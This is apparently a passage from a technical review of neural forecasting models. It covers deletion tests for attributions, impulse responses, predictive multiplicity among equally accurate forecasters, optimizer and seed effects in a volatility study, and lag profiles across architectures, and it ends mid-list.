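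Two precautions make deletion tests more informative. Šimić and colleagues recommend using several masks and comparing the results of deleting the most important values first with those of deleting the least important first. If both orders damage the output equally fast, the mask is probably causing the damage. The second precaution is to fill in masked values from their neighbours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared four variants of integrated gradients on images. When a fixed value served as the mask, the two orders ranked the variants differently, and one variant came last in one order and first in the other. The rankings agreed when masked pixels were given values predicted from their neighbours plus some noise. Disagreement shows that at least one of the two tests is unreliable, though agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is correct.

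### Simulated shocks

A dynamic impulse response can also have a known answer if a researcher simulates the same system with and without a shock. Cabanilla and Go (2019), in *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions*, did this for two weakly linked chaotic series:

next x = x × (3.8 − 3.8x − 0.02y)

next y = y × (3.5 − 3.5y − 0.1x)

A neural network and a linear vector autoregression were trained on 850 steps, then run forward for 20 steps after 0.1 was added to y. The true response of x stayed close to zero for about ten steps and then swung widely, but both models' responses stayed close to zero throughout.

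The network failed this test even though it forecast much better than the linear model when there was no shock, with a typical error for x of 0.087 over ten steps, compared with 0.293. But that error is still about as large as the response to the shock after ten steps. The shock changes the next x by less than 0.002, and small differences then grow by roughly half at each step, so the response takes about ten steps to reach 0.1.

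Chaos explains why the network could not predict the exact path, but it does not explain why the network's response stayed flat. A network that had learned the chaotic rule would also have produced two diverging paths, even if both were wrong. When run forward, this network apparently behaved like a more stable system than the one that generated its data. Cabanilla and Go suggest adding random noise to the simulated system itself, so that the training data show how the system reacts to disturbances.

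The experiment covers one shock at one starting point, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. A better test would average the responses over many starting points and score the early steps, where accurate prediction is possible, separately from later ones.

Virolainen's simulations test only the recovery of the shocks, which is a necessary step towards estimating the impulse responses. Cabanilla and Go changed the observed value of y instead of applying a shock, so they avoided the ambiguity about shocks that Gouriéroux and Lee describe.

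## Can forecasters tie on accuracy and still behave differently?

Suppose the next four daily values of a series are 11, 9, 11 and 9. One forecaster predicts 10 every day, and another predicts 12, 8, 12 and 8. Both miss every value by 1, so both have an MSE of 1, even though their forecasts differ by 2 every day. A forecaster that ignores the swings in this series can therefore have the same error score as one that exaggerates them.

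Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace the study of such ties to the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 Breiman named them the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several accounts of the same events conflict. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given class whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + tolerance

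If the lowest MSE in the class is 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.05, both forecasters above belong to the set. A looser tolerance or a richer class of models makes the set larger. Nobody can list every network in the set, so researchers train many networks and keep those within the tolerance.

Models with similar accuracy can make conflicting predictions for the same case. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, called this predictive multiplicity and measured it in models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Forecasts are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so the natural measure of disagreement between forecasters is how far apart their forecasts are.

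### How far apart can two tied forecasters be?

The prediction distance D between two models is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the same data. In the example it is 2. It follows directly from the models' errors, because the actual value cancels when we subtract one error from the other:

forecast of A − forecast of B = error of B − error of A

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

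D² = r_A² + r_B² − 2c × r_A × r_B

Here r_A and r_B are the two root-mean-square errors, and c is the correlation between the errors, assuming that they average zero. If both models have the same error r, this simplifies to

D = r × √(2(1 − c))

In the example, r is 1 and the errors always have opposite signs, so c is −1 and D is 2. This is the maximum, since two forecasters with the same error r can be at most 2r apart.

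In their volatility study, Cortesi and colleagues found that different networks' errors had correlations of 0.986 to 0.999. Even with correlations this high, two networks' forecasts can differ by 17% of the typical forecast error. With a typical error of r = 0.627 and a correlation of c = 0.986, the distance between the forecasts is 0.627 × √0.028, or about 0.105. The correlations are so high mainly because no network can predict the day's random shock, which is therefore part of every network's error.

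Prediction distance also determines how much an analyst gains by averaging two forecasts:

MSE of the average forecast = average of the two MSEs − D²/4

In the example, the average forecasts are 11, 9, 11 and 9, which are exactly right. For two volatility networks 0.105 apart, averaging lowers the NMSE by about 0.004.

In the first version of their paper, Cortesi and colleagues averaged networks trained with three different optimizers and got a lower error than the best single network. They took this as a sign that each optimizer had found a partly different component of the signal. But by the formula, averaging any two equally accurate networks that disagree lowers the error, even if they differ only in their random seed. The gain would support their interpretation only if it were larger than the gain from averaging three networks trained with the same optimizer.

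### Why noisy targets leave more room

Suppose each target is the sum of the best possible forecast from the window and unpredictable noise with variance s². If a forecaster deviates from the best forecast by a root-mean-square amount d, its MSE is s² + d².

A deviation of 0.06 therefore adds 0.0036 to the MSE. If the noise variance is 0.39, roughly the MSE in the volatility study, this is an increase of less than 1%, and few analysts would reject a model over so small an increase. The same deviation raises the MSE by 36% when the noise variance is 0.01.

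Two forecasters that each deviate from the best possible forecast by a root-mean-square 0.06 have the same expected MSE. Their forecasts differ from each other by 0.085 if their deviations are uncorrelated, and by 0.12 if they deviate in opposite directions. When the target is noisier, forecasters can deviate further from the best forecast and still have an error within a given percentage of the lowest possible.

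### Twelve ways to train a volatility forecaster

Cortesi and colleagues collected daily prices for the shares in the S&P 500 from January 2000 to December 2024, using each share only while it belonged to the index. This avoids a sample made up only of companies that survived. They estimated each day's variance from its opening, highest, lowest and closing prices:

variance = 0.5 × [ln(high ÷ low)]² − 0.386 × [ln(close ÷ open)]²

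The networks predict the standardised logarithm of this variance for the next day. Cortesi and colleagues combined four architectures with three optimizers, giving twelve configurations. SGD moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error, Adam scales the step separately for each weight, and Muon adjusts whole weight matrices together. For each configuration, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay on validation data, then trained 13 networks with different random seeds.

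The final networks were trained on 2.29 million observations up to December 2019 and tested on 564,795 observations from 21 May 2020 onwards. The 100 trading days in between match the length of the lookback window, so they apparently served only as inputs. The networks therefore never had to predict the market crash of March 2020.

The study also includes three linear models. Ordinary least squares (OLS) fits a coefficient to each of the 100 lags, and LASSO adds a penalty that sets many of those coefficients to zero. The heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR) uses only three inputs, the averages of the last 5, 22 and 66 days. The table gives the NMSE on the test set and, for the networks, the standard deviation across the 13 seeds.

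| Model | Adam | Muon | SGD | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.5752 ± 0.0012 | 0.5770 ± 0.0002 | 0.5781 ± 0.0040 | |
| Convolutional | 0.5747 ± 0.0015 | 0.5758 ± 0.0007 | 0.5905 ± 0.0147 | |
| LSTM | 0.5769 ± 0.0026 | 0.5783 ± 0.0018 | 0.5899 ± 0.0203 | |
| Transformer | 0.5751 ± 0.0016 | 0.5764 ± 0.0032 | 0.5761 ± 0.0015 | |
| OLS | | | | 0.5751 |
| LASSO | | | | 0.5771 |
| HAR | | | | 0.5671 |

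Ten of the twelve neural configurations have average errors within 0.6% of each other. The other two, the convolutional network and the LSTM trained with SGD, have higher average errors, and their errors vary much more between seeds.

HAR is the most accurate model in the table, with only four fitted numbers. This is odd because a HAR forecast, like an OLS forecast, is a weighted sum of the 100 lags, so OLS could have reproduced it exactly and must fit the training data at least as well. With over two million observations, OLS should not overfit much. HAR's advantage may come from a change in the market between the training and test periods, or from a difference in how the study processed the data. In either case, the networks' near-tie with OLS does not mean they reached the lowest possible error.

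### No significant difference is not equality

Cortesi and colleagues compared mean NMSE across all 66 pairs of the twelve configurations, with 13 runs per configuration. They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups in a pair to have different variances. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant difference in only seven pairs.

The other 59 pairs may not be equally accurate. The largest gap in the table, 0.0157, is between the convolutional networks trained with Adam and with SGD. The test does not reject equality for this pair because the SGD runs vary widely. But it does reject equality for the convolutional network and the MLP trained with Muon, which differ by only 0.0012 and hardly vary between runs.

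To show that two configurations are practically equal, an analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the first configuration is worse by at least the margin and one against the possibility that it is better by at least the margin. If the analyst can reject both, the difference lies within the margin. The result depends heavily on which margin the analyst chooses:

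| Margin in NMSE | Pairs shown to be equivalent, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 31 |
| 0.010 | 45 |

All 21 pairs that fail at the widest margin include the convolutional network or the LSTM trained with SGD. The difference between the MLPs trained with Adam and Muon is statistically significant under Welch's test, but small enough to pass at the 0.005 margin.

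A margin of 0.005 is less than 1% of the typical NMSE, but it is about two thirds of the largest improvement available in the study, HAR's 0.0076 lead over the best neural configuration. Cortesi and colleagues describe their margins as exploratory. An analyst who wants to claim a tie should choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how much accuracy matters for the application.

Both kinds of test treat the test set as fixed, so they measure how the results vary between training runs but not how they would vary in another period. If two networks each have an error of 0.627 and their forecasts are 0.105 apart, their squared errors for one share on one day typically differ by about 0.13. With 564,795 independent observations, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.0002. But shares often become volatile together. If each of the roughly 1,150 test days counted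 as a single observation, the standard error would be about 0.004, or 0.006 in NMSE. The correct figure is probably between the two, so many of the gaps in the NMSE table could change sign in another five years of data.

### Different optimizers or different seeds?

Networks trained the same way with different seeds also make different predictions, so the distance between optimizers is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between seeds. Cortesi and colleagues computed the prediction distance for every pair of the 13 repeated fits on the full test set. They also ran a smaller paired experiment with three sets of starting weights for each architecture. For each set, all three optimizers started from the same weights and went through the data in the same order.

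For each pair of optimizers, the table shows the average distance between fits from one optimizer and fits from the other. The baseline is the average distance between fits from the same optimizer. If the two optimizers have different baselines, the table shows the larger one.

| Networks | Repeated fits: same optimizer | Repeated fits: different optimizers | Paired runs: same optimizer | Paired runs: different optimizers |
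|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD and Adam | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| MLP, SGD and Muon | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.079 |
| MLP, Adam and Muon | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Convolutional, SGD and Adam | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Convolutional, SGD and Muon | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.044 | 0.087 |
| Convolutional, Adam and Muon | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.044 | 0.079 |
| LSTM, SGD and Adam | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.087 |
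| LSTM, SGD and Muon | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.106 |
| LSTM, Adam and Muon | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| Transformer, SGD and Adam | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Transformer, SGD and Muon | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Transformer, Adam and Muon | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

In the repeated fits, the distance between optimizers exceeds the baseline in nine of the twelve comparisons. The 95% interval for the ratio of distance to baseline excludes 1 in only four of these nine: Adam against Muon for the MLP, the convolutional network and the LSTM, and Adam against SGD for the transformer. For the LSTM, two SGD fits are further apart on average than an SGD fit and an Adam fit.

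In eleven of the twelve comparisons between paired runs, switching the optimizer changes the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as switching the starting weights. The exception is the transformer with Adam and Muon, where the ratio is 1.01. The MLPs trained with SGD and Adam are the closest in accuracy. Their root-mean-square errors differ by 0.00002, but their predictions differ by 0.059, nearly 3,000 times as much.

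The effect of the training method is clearer in the paired runs partly because the networks vary less between seeds. Paired runs with the same optimizer differ only in their starting weights, while the repeated fits also differ in the order of the data. For MLPs trained with SGD, the average distance between seeds is at most 0.018 in the paired runs and 0.075 in the repeated fits. The paired runs are good evidence that the training method affects which function a network learns. But the repeated fits show that this effect is often no larger than the variation an analyst would get by retraining, at least with SGD.

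The paired runs also don't isolate the optimizer's update rule, because each configuration kept its own learning rate and weight decay. For the MLP, the weight decay was 0.91 with Muon, 0.01 with Adam and 0.002 with SGD, so some of the difference between these networks could come from how strongly training penalised large weights. The runs also used only three sets of starting weights.

Cortesi and colleagues tested more directly whether the training method determines which solution a network reaches. They trained an MLP already fitted with SGD for 20 more passes through the data, once at the original learning rate and once at a tenth of it. With the smaller rate, the training error fell to 0.432, versus 0.441 with the original rate, and the error surface around the network became about three times as sharply curved. This shows that the original network had stopped where it did partly because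 of its step size. The effects were weaker or mixed in some other configurations, especially with Adam and Muon.

The two continued networks ended 0.055 apart, and even the one with the unchanged learning rate moved 0.043 from where it started. Longer training can therefore change an MLP's predictions almost as much as switching from SGD to Adam did in the paired runs.

All these distances are small compared with the variation the networks' forecasts share. An NMSE of 0.575 implies that well-calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.54. Even at the largest paired distance, 0.106, two such sets of forecasts have a correlation of about 0.98. The networks make similar predictions on most days, though Cortesi and colleagues' description of the functions as qualitatively different may be true of their responses to unusual inputs.

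Conversely, networks can rely on different but highly correlated lags and make nearly identical predictions. Researchers call this procedural multiplicity, because the models differ in how they reach a prediction rather than in the prediction itself. Albini and colleagues note that Hibbeln, Kopp and Urban (2026) studied both kinds of multiplicity in forecasts of recovery rates, the share of a defaulted loan that the lender gets back. An analyst needs SHAP or impulse responses, as well as prediction distances, to detect procedural differences.

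### Similar returns, different amounts of trading

Small differences between forecasts can matter more when the forecasts are used to make decisions. Cortesi and colleagues sorted the shares each day into five equal groups by predicted volatility, then simulated a portfolio that held equal amounts of every share in a group. Turnover is the fraction of the portfolio that the investor replaces each day. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, here without subtracting the interest rate.

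For the most volatile group from 2000 to 2024, two of the MLPs compare as follows:

| MLP trained with | Test NMSE | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.5766 | 12.4% | 0.420 | 16.3% |
| Muon | 0.5778 | 12.3% | 0.411 | 10.5% |

The SGD network requires 55% more trading than the Muon network for almost the same return. Each replacement involves one sale and one purchase. If each of these costs 0.05% of its value, trading would cost about 4.1% a year with the SGD network and 2.6% with the Muon network. The returns in the table don't include trading costs.

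The networks were trained on data from most of the 24-year period. But the result also holds in the test period alone, with turnovers of 16.5% and 10.7% and Sharpe ratios of 0.849 and 0.850.

In the first version of the study, Cortesi and colleagues reported that turnover differed by a factor of nearly three at similar Sharpe ratios. The revised version reports smaller differences. Among the neural networks, the highest turnover is 58% above the lowest in the most volatile group and 41% above it in the calmest group. The optimizer with the lowest turnover is SGD for the convolutional network and the LSTM but Muon for the MLP, while the transformer's turnover hardly depends on the optimizer.

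These portfolios use one representative network per configuration, so the study doesn't measure how much turnover varies between seeds. The low turnover of the MLP trained with Muon is probably stable, because its repeated fits are only 0.012 apart on average. Repeated fits of the MLP trained with SGD are 0.075 apart, so another seed could give a noticeably different turnover.

Prediction distance alone would not show which network trades more. Turnover depends on how often shares move between groups, which depends on how much their predicted ranking changes from day to day. Adding a constant to every forecast increases the prediction distance without causing any trades, while small daily fluctuations in the forecasts of shares near a group boundary can cause many.

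### Forecast paths that cross

The volatility networks predict a single day. Forecasters that output several future values can also disagree about the path. Suppose that today's value is 10 and two models forecast the next two days:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap on day 1 | Gap on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths | 11, then 12 | 10, then 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossing paths | 11, then 10 | 10, then 11 | 1 | 1 |

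The gaps are the same in both rows. But in the first row both models predict a rise between the two days, while in the second one predicts a fall and the other a rise. Comparing the models separately at each horizon would miss this difference.

In their October 2026 paper, Albini and colleagues distinguish three levels of disagreement. Pointwise measures pool all individual forecasts, horizon-wise measures evaluate each step ahead separately, and temporal measures compare complete paths. They prove that even a strict limit on the gap at every horizon controls only the size of the gaps. If models may differ by at most 0.1 at each step, one path can still fall from 10.1 to 10.0 while the other rises from 10.0 to 10.1.

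They also derive how much two members of a Rashomon set can disagree about a single forecast. If the set requires an MSE of at most L over T starting dates and H horizons, the total squared error can be at most T × H × L. In the worst case, a model makes this entire error in one forecast and is perfect everywhere else. Two such models can err in opposite directions, so the largest possible gap is

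2 × √(T × H × L)

The bound grows with the square root of the number of horizons when the score is MSE. For 100 starting dates and an MSE limit of 1, it is 20 with one horizon and 40 with four. If the score is the mean absolute error, the bound grows in direct proportion to the number of horizons.

This worst case is extremely pessimistic. For the volatility study's 564,795 test observations, the formula allows a gap of more than 900 standardised units in a single forecast, while typical distances between the networks were around 0.1. A network would have to predict all the noise in the rest of the test set to come near the bound. The bound shows that a good average score guarantees little about any particular forecast, but it isn't an estimate of how much trained networks will disagree. The root-mean-square distance over all forecasts cannot exceed 2√L, however long the horizon.

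Albini and colleagues trained 19 neural architectures on 11 public datasets, including electricity demand, exchange rates, cash withdrawals and weather. They varied the random seed, learning rate, batch size, window length and choice of inputs. For each target series, they kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best, then measured disagreement among them on separate test data. On average, 14% of the trained models qualified, and the number kept per series ranged from 1 to 1,435.

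At a typical starting date, the two models that disagreed most about direction moved in opposite directions on 84% of steps. This figure is a maximum over all pairs, so it tends to rise with the number of models. The pair that disagreed most on average over all dates moved in opposite directions on 57% of steps. On an average step, 20% of the models went against the majority, which is probably the most informative figure for a typical model.

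The gaps between two models' forecasts at individual horizons did not help much to predict how far their paths differed in direction, shape, timing or frequency content. Across pairs of models and starting dates, the average gap had a rank correlation of 0.99 with a path measure that simply combines the gaps, but its average correlations with those four kinds of disagreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.47.

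Two features of the design make the disagreement look larger. The 5% tolerance is much wider than the 0.6% range of the ten closest volatility configurations, so some of the models differ in accuracy as well as behaviour. The direction measure also has a negligible threshold, so it counts even very small changes. If the best forecast of an exchange rate is nearly flat, two good models can disagree about direction at every step and still predict almost the same values.

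### What would a decision-maker do differently?

Albini and colleagues also compared forecast features that planners might act on, such as the height and timing of the peak. On average, the highest and lowest predicted peaks in a set differed by three times the best model's average error, and the predicted peak times differed by 57% of the horizon. Nearly flat forecasts alone can't explain these differences, because the heights differ too.

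In one example from Queensland, 332 near-optimal models forecast the next day's electricity demand, and 165 put the peak in the evening while 167 put it on the following morning. An operator deciding when to run an extra generator would get a different answer depending on which model they deployed. For New South Wales, the predicted increase in demand at the peak ranged from 1.2 to 10.9 times the error of a simple seasonal forecast.

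In another example, 75 of 173 models predicted that the price of Bitcoin would rise over the following week, and 98 predicted a fall. This split is less surprising, because if past values are little help in predicting the direction of the price, accurate models can easily disagree about it. An investor should treat the disagreement as a sign that the direction is uncertain rather than look for the model that is right.

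The case study measures only whether forecasts differ in ways that could change a decision. It doesn't simulate the decisions or their costs. It also doesn't separate the effects of architecture, seed and inputs, so it can't show which of the three matters most.

### Do ties disappear at longer horizons?

Two models can be equally accurate at one forecast horizon but not at another. In *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting*, Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) therefore define a separate Rashomon set for each number of steps ahead. They study chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially, and claim that the set shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. They reason that two models that start out close make increasingly different forecasts, so they cannot both remain accurate.

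The proof assumes that the difference between two models' MSEs is at least some positive constant times their squared prediction distance. The example at the start of this section contradicts this assumption, since its two forecasters have the same MSE but their predictions are 2 apart. In general, the predictions of two models with the same MSE can be any distance up to 2r apart, because D = r × √(2(1 − c)).

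Ties can even return at long horizons. Suppose two models imitate the chaotic system well but forecast so far ahead that their paths are unrelated to the real one and to each other. If the series has variance V, each model has an MSE of 2V. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain the same actual values. Their prediction distance is √(2V), so the models are as far from each other as from the actual values.

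Kale and colleagues also report that the measured sets shrank at close to the predicted rate in a simulated chaotic system. But they adjusted the tolerance at each horizon to keep between 10 and 100 models in the set, so its size is a poor test of the theory. Albini and colleagues found that disagreement between near-optimal models usually grew with the horizon.

The more useful part of the work by Kale and colleagues is a method for choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy. It picks the model whose forecasts lead to the best decisions on validation data. In forecasts of wind power, traffic and weather, they report that this raised utility by 18% to 34% over the most accurate model, while averaging the near-optimal models raised it by 7% to 12%. The analyst has to specify how bad each kind of error is, which is often difficult, but the method addresses the choice more directly than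 comparing very small differences in NMSE.

### When is equal error most likely to hide a difference?

Equally accurate forecasters can differ most when their errors are large. Two forecasters of a target with variance 1 can be up to 1.5 apart if both have an NMSE of 0.57, but only 0.2 apart if both have an NMSE of 0.01. Trained networks usually stay well below these limits, but equal accuracy is still weaker evidence of similar behavior for noisy targets such as volatility, prices and returns than for a regular daily load curve.

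Ties are more likely when the test period is short or many series move together, because the analyst then can't measure small differences in accuracy. For example, half a million forecasts for 500 shares contain far less independent information than half a million unrelated forecasts.

Averages also hide differences concentrated in rare situations. If two forecasters agree on 99 days and differ by 1 on the hundredth, their prediction distance is 0.1, the same as if they differed by 0.1 every day. On the hundredth day, one might be too high by 0.5 and the other too low by 0.5, so their errors would still tie. Plotting the size of their disagreement against recent volatility would show whether they disagree mainly in turbulent markets, where it matters most.

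Correlated lags increase the risk that equally accurate forecasters will behave differently. Two networks can rely on different neighbouring lags and be equally accurate throughout the test period, with their forecasts diverging only when the usual correlation between those lags breaks down.

The risk is also greater when the decision depends on something the error score does not measure, such as a ranking, the timing of a peak or the direction of a change. An analyst can check this before deployment by running the near-optimal models through the decision rule and counting how often the decision changes. Including several seeds of each model shows how many of those changes ordinary retraining would cause.

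## Do recurrent, convolutional, transformer and MLP forecasters rely on different lags?

Several studies have found that different architectures have different lag profiles, but the differences have not been consistent across datasets. Some of these differences probably have simpler causes, such as a pooling layer that drops the latest value or a SHAP calculation run on the wrong model.

### Lags and responses in the volatility networks

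The volatility study is the most thorough of these comparisons. Cortesi and colleagues found that recent lags dominate the convolutional networks' SHAP profiles with all three optimizers. In the first version of the paper, lags 1 to 4 mattered most, followed by lags of about 62 to 64, regardless of optimizer.

The second group may reflect a real pattern. Companies in the S&P 500 publish results every quarter, or about every 63 trading days. If results made a share volatile 63 trading days before tomorrow, the next results may be due tomorrow. An analyst could check this in the study's ordinary least squares model. A peak in its coefficients at the same lags would show that the pattern is in the data and not peculiar to convolutional networks.

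Even if the pattern is real, it adds little to average accuracy. HAR, the most accurate model in the study, cannot give lag 63 its own weight. It weights every lag from 23 to 66 equally and gives no weight to older ones.

The optimizer mattered more for the LSTM. When trained with Muon, its profile has a band of importance in the middle of the window that is missing when it is trained with Adam. In the first version of their paper, Cortesi and colleagues took this to mean that Muon helps the network use long-term memory, while Adam leaves its recurrent structure underused.

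But the additional lags don't seem to improve the forecasts. In the paired runs, the LSTMs trained with Muon fitted the training data more closely than those trained with Adam (an MSE of 0.439 against 0.447). In the repeated fits, Muon did no better than Adam on test data (an NMSE of 0.578 against 0.577). The network may therefore have learned some of its mid-window dependence from noise in the training data.

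The SHAP estimator may also exaggerate the contrast. Cortesi and colleagues note that some of their sampling-based SHAP estimates are exactly zero and appear as gaps in the log-scale charts. KernelSHAP typically produces such zeros when its feature selection is on. They turned it off for the transformer but don't mention it when describing the LSTM protocol. If it was on for the LSTMs, a weak band in the Adam profile could have vanished while a slightly stronger one in the Muon profile remained. An unusual sample of windows is a less likely explanation, because they used the same windows to explain both sets of LSTMs.

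The impulse responses differ between optimizers even for the convolutional networks, whose SHAP profiles are similar. In the first version, the lag-1 curves were S-shaped with Adam and Muon, dampening large shocks, and flatter with SGD. The differences in curvature and damping remain in the revised version.

This is a difference of degree, because these networks are built from linear operations and ReLUs, so their response curves consist of straight segments whichever optimizer is used. An S-shaped curve just has more bends, or bends in different places.

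The ends of the curves are also unreliable. According to the first version, Cortesi and colleagues clipped each share's values at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of its training data. For normally distributed values, those limits are about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, but the curves extend to 4, so roughly the outer third of each curve covers values that rarely or never appeared in training. Damping between −2 and 2 would be much better evidence of what the networks learned about large shocks.

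### What about the MLP and the transformer?

Cortesi and colleagues also plotted lag profiles and response surfaces for the MLP and the transformer, but the first version of their paper discusses specific lags only for the recurrent and convolutional models. The study's numbers still provide some indirect evidence about the other two.

For the transformer, doubling the number of coalitions changed the profile by 0.034 with Adam but only 0.003 with SGD. KernelSHAP has no error from sampling coalitions when a forecaster is additive, so the transformer trained with SGD may have weaker interactions between lags. The evidence is only suggestive, because a profile concentrated on a few lags could also be this stable.

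One network's lag profile is probably representative of the MLP trained with Muon, because forecasts from repeated fits differ by only 0.012 on average. In a linear model, moving a weight of 0.05 between two lags with a correlation below 0.9 changes the forecasts by at least 0.022. If the fits are close to linear, they therefore have little room to use noticeably different lags. Fits of the MLP trained with SGD vary much more, so the lags they use could differ more too.

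### Which claims survived the revision?

In the first version, Cortesi and colleagues wrote that SGD makes both the convolutional network and the LSTM rely almost exclusively on the most recent lags. This was hard to reconcile with their finding that the convolutional network relied on the same distant lags under all three optimizers.

The LSTM evidence came from a single representative network, even though LSTMs trained with SGD vary about twice as much between seeds as those trained with Adam or Muon. The revised charts are a much better basis for comparison because they summarise all 13 repeated fits. The remaining contrast for the LSTM is between Muon and Adam.

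Short training may also explain the short memory under SGD. In the revised study, the convolutional network and the LSTM trained with SGD made seven passes through the data, while most other configurations made 50 and the transformers 25. Recurrent networks often learn short-range dependence first, because the training signal weakens as it travels back through many steps. An LSTM that stopped early could therefore rely on recent lags with any optimizer. The paired runs include LSTMs trained with SGD for 50 passes, though at a different learning rate. Comparing their profiles with those of the seven-pass networks would be a useful first check.

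Some of SGD's apparent instability also disappeared in the revision. The NMSE of the transformer trained with SGD fell from 0.5884 to 0.5761, and its standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.0177 to 0.0015. The instability evidently depended on how Cortesi and colleagues had set up the earlier runs, not only on the optimizer.

They also argued at first that the differences between optimizers were not due to random seeds, partly on the grounds that the difference surfaces had coherent shapes, whereas seed noise should look unstructured. That reasoning fails because each trained network is a continuous function, so subtracting one seed's surface from another's also gives a coherent shape. The right comparison is with the difference surface of two seeds trained with the same optimizer.

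The other reason was more persuasive. When a network trained with Adam was trained further with SGD, its response curve became like that of an ordinary SGD network. Switching from SGD to Adam restored the curvature. Switching from Adam to SGD after only 500 steps produced a final network almost identical to one trained with SGD throughout.

Continued training changes a network even when the optimizer stays the same, so the experiment needs a control that keeps the original optimizer. The revised interventions have such a control, but they change the learning rate or batch size instead of the optimizer. The revision also measures the effect of seeds directly, and it is too large to dismiss.

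### How much comes from the seed?

The distances between repeated fits allow a rough split between the effects of the seed and the training method. Let C be the typical distance between a network trained with optimizer A and one trained with optimizer B. Let W_A and W_B be the typical distances between seeds of the same optimizer, and let M be the distance between the two optimizers' average forecasts. For root-mean-square distances,

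C² = M² + (W_A² + W_B²)/2

The last term is what we would expect from seeds alone. M²/C² is therefore the share of the squared distance that comes from the training method, including its learning rate, weight decay and training length. The table applies this formula to the average distances that Cortesi and colleagues report, so the percentages are approximate.

| Architecture | Adam and Muon | Adam and SGD | Muon and SGD |
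|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70% | 38% | 60% |
| Convolutional | 47% | 37% | 47% |
| LSTM | 48% | 15% | 30% |
| Transformer | 21% | 43% | 25% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the seed accounts for more than half of the squared distance, so comparing one network from each optimizer would often show mostly differences due to the seed.

These figures are for forecasts, not lag profiles. The same formula would work for profiles if W_A, W_B and C measured the root-mean-square difference between two profiles across the lags. The percentages could then be quite different, because networks can use different correlated lags and still make similar forecasts.

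Cortesi and colleagues computed the distances between all 14,028 pairs of their 168 networks, including pairs with different architectures. But their analysis of seed variation compares only optimizers within the same architecture. The study also uses only one dataset, so it can't show whether a difference between an LSTM and a convolutional network would hold for other data, such as electricity demand.

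### Three architectures on three datasets

Zhao and colleagues applied TempShap to an LSTM, a transformer and the linear model DLinear to look for a consistent difference between them. They used datasets of weather, electricity-transformer temperatures and exchange rates. Each model received 24 time steps. The table shows the average lag, weighted by importance, with positions converted so that lag 1 is the most recent. If all 24 steps were equally important, the average lag would be 12.5.

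| Dataset | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Electricity transformer | 11.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Exchange rates | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The LSTM relied on the most recent values on the weather and exchange-rate data, and the transformer did so on the electricity data. Zhao and colleagues conclude there is no consistent order and describe most of the profiles as nearly uniform.

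In a standard decomposition of the variation in these nine numbers, architecture accounts for 47%, dataset for 11% and particular combinations of the two for 42%. The 47% is misleading, because more than half of the total variation comes from one network, the LSTM for exchange rates. How strongly this LSTM favors recent values also depends on how TempShap fills in missing ones. When Zhao and colleagues filled them in with values that were likely given the known ones, instead of the training mean, the LSTM's average lag rose by 3.0 to about 12.7, slightly longer than that of a flat profile.

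The three models also differ in accuracy. On exchange rates, DLinear's error was 3.4% of a naive forecast's, while the LSTM's was 38% and the transformer's 37%. A difference in lags between DLinear and the LSTM could therefore reflect how well each model learned the task. The LSTM and the transformer have similar errors on all three datasets, so comparing them is fairer. Neither consistently used more recent values than the other.

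The exchange-rate results also show that a flat profile may mean only that the lags are interchangeable, so it is not evidence of long memory. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, for which the best forecast is the latest value. But 24 consecutive daily rates are nearly identical compared with how much rates vary over several years, so DLinear can average them in many ways and still forecast well.

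Profiles with the same average lag can also differ greatly. One with half its weight on lag 1 and half on lag 24 has the same average as one spread evenly over lags 1 to 24. The shape of the exchange-rate transformer's profile is uncertain. With the number of orderings used for the main results, about 16% of its importance fell on different lags than in a more precise estimate, compared with about 2% or less for the other eight models.

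Zhao and colleagues compared single training runs, so their comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the random seed. They trained each model with three seeds for their deletion test, and computing the average lags for all of those runs would give a first estimate of the seed's effect.

### Did the convolutional network ignore yesterday?

Smaller studies report sharper contrasts. Valensky and Mohaghegh, in *Evaluating Transparency*, trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a decision tree on daily S&P 500 prices and volumes from 1982 to 2023. According to SHAP, the LSTM and the decision tree relied mainly on lag 1, while the convolutional network relied on lags 2 and 3 and did not use lag 1. LIME, which fits a simple model to forecasts for slightly altered inputs, showed the same pattern.

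Valensky and Mohaghegh suggest that slightly older prices capture the underlying patterns better. A more likely explanation is that lag 1 never reached the output. The network's first layer has a kernel size of 2, and the next layer takes the maximum of each pair of results. Suppose the window has 60 days and the layers add no padding, which is a common default:

1. The first layer produces 59 results, one for each pair of neighbouring days.
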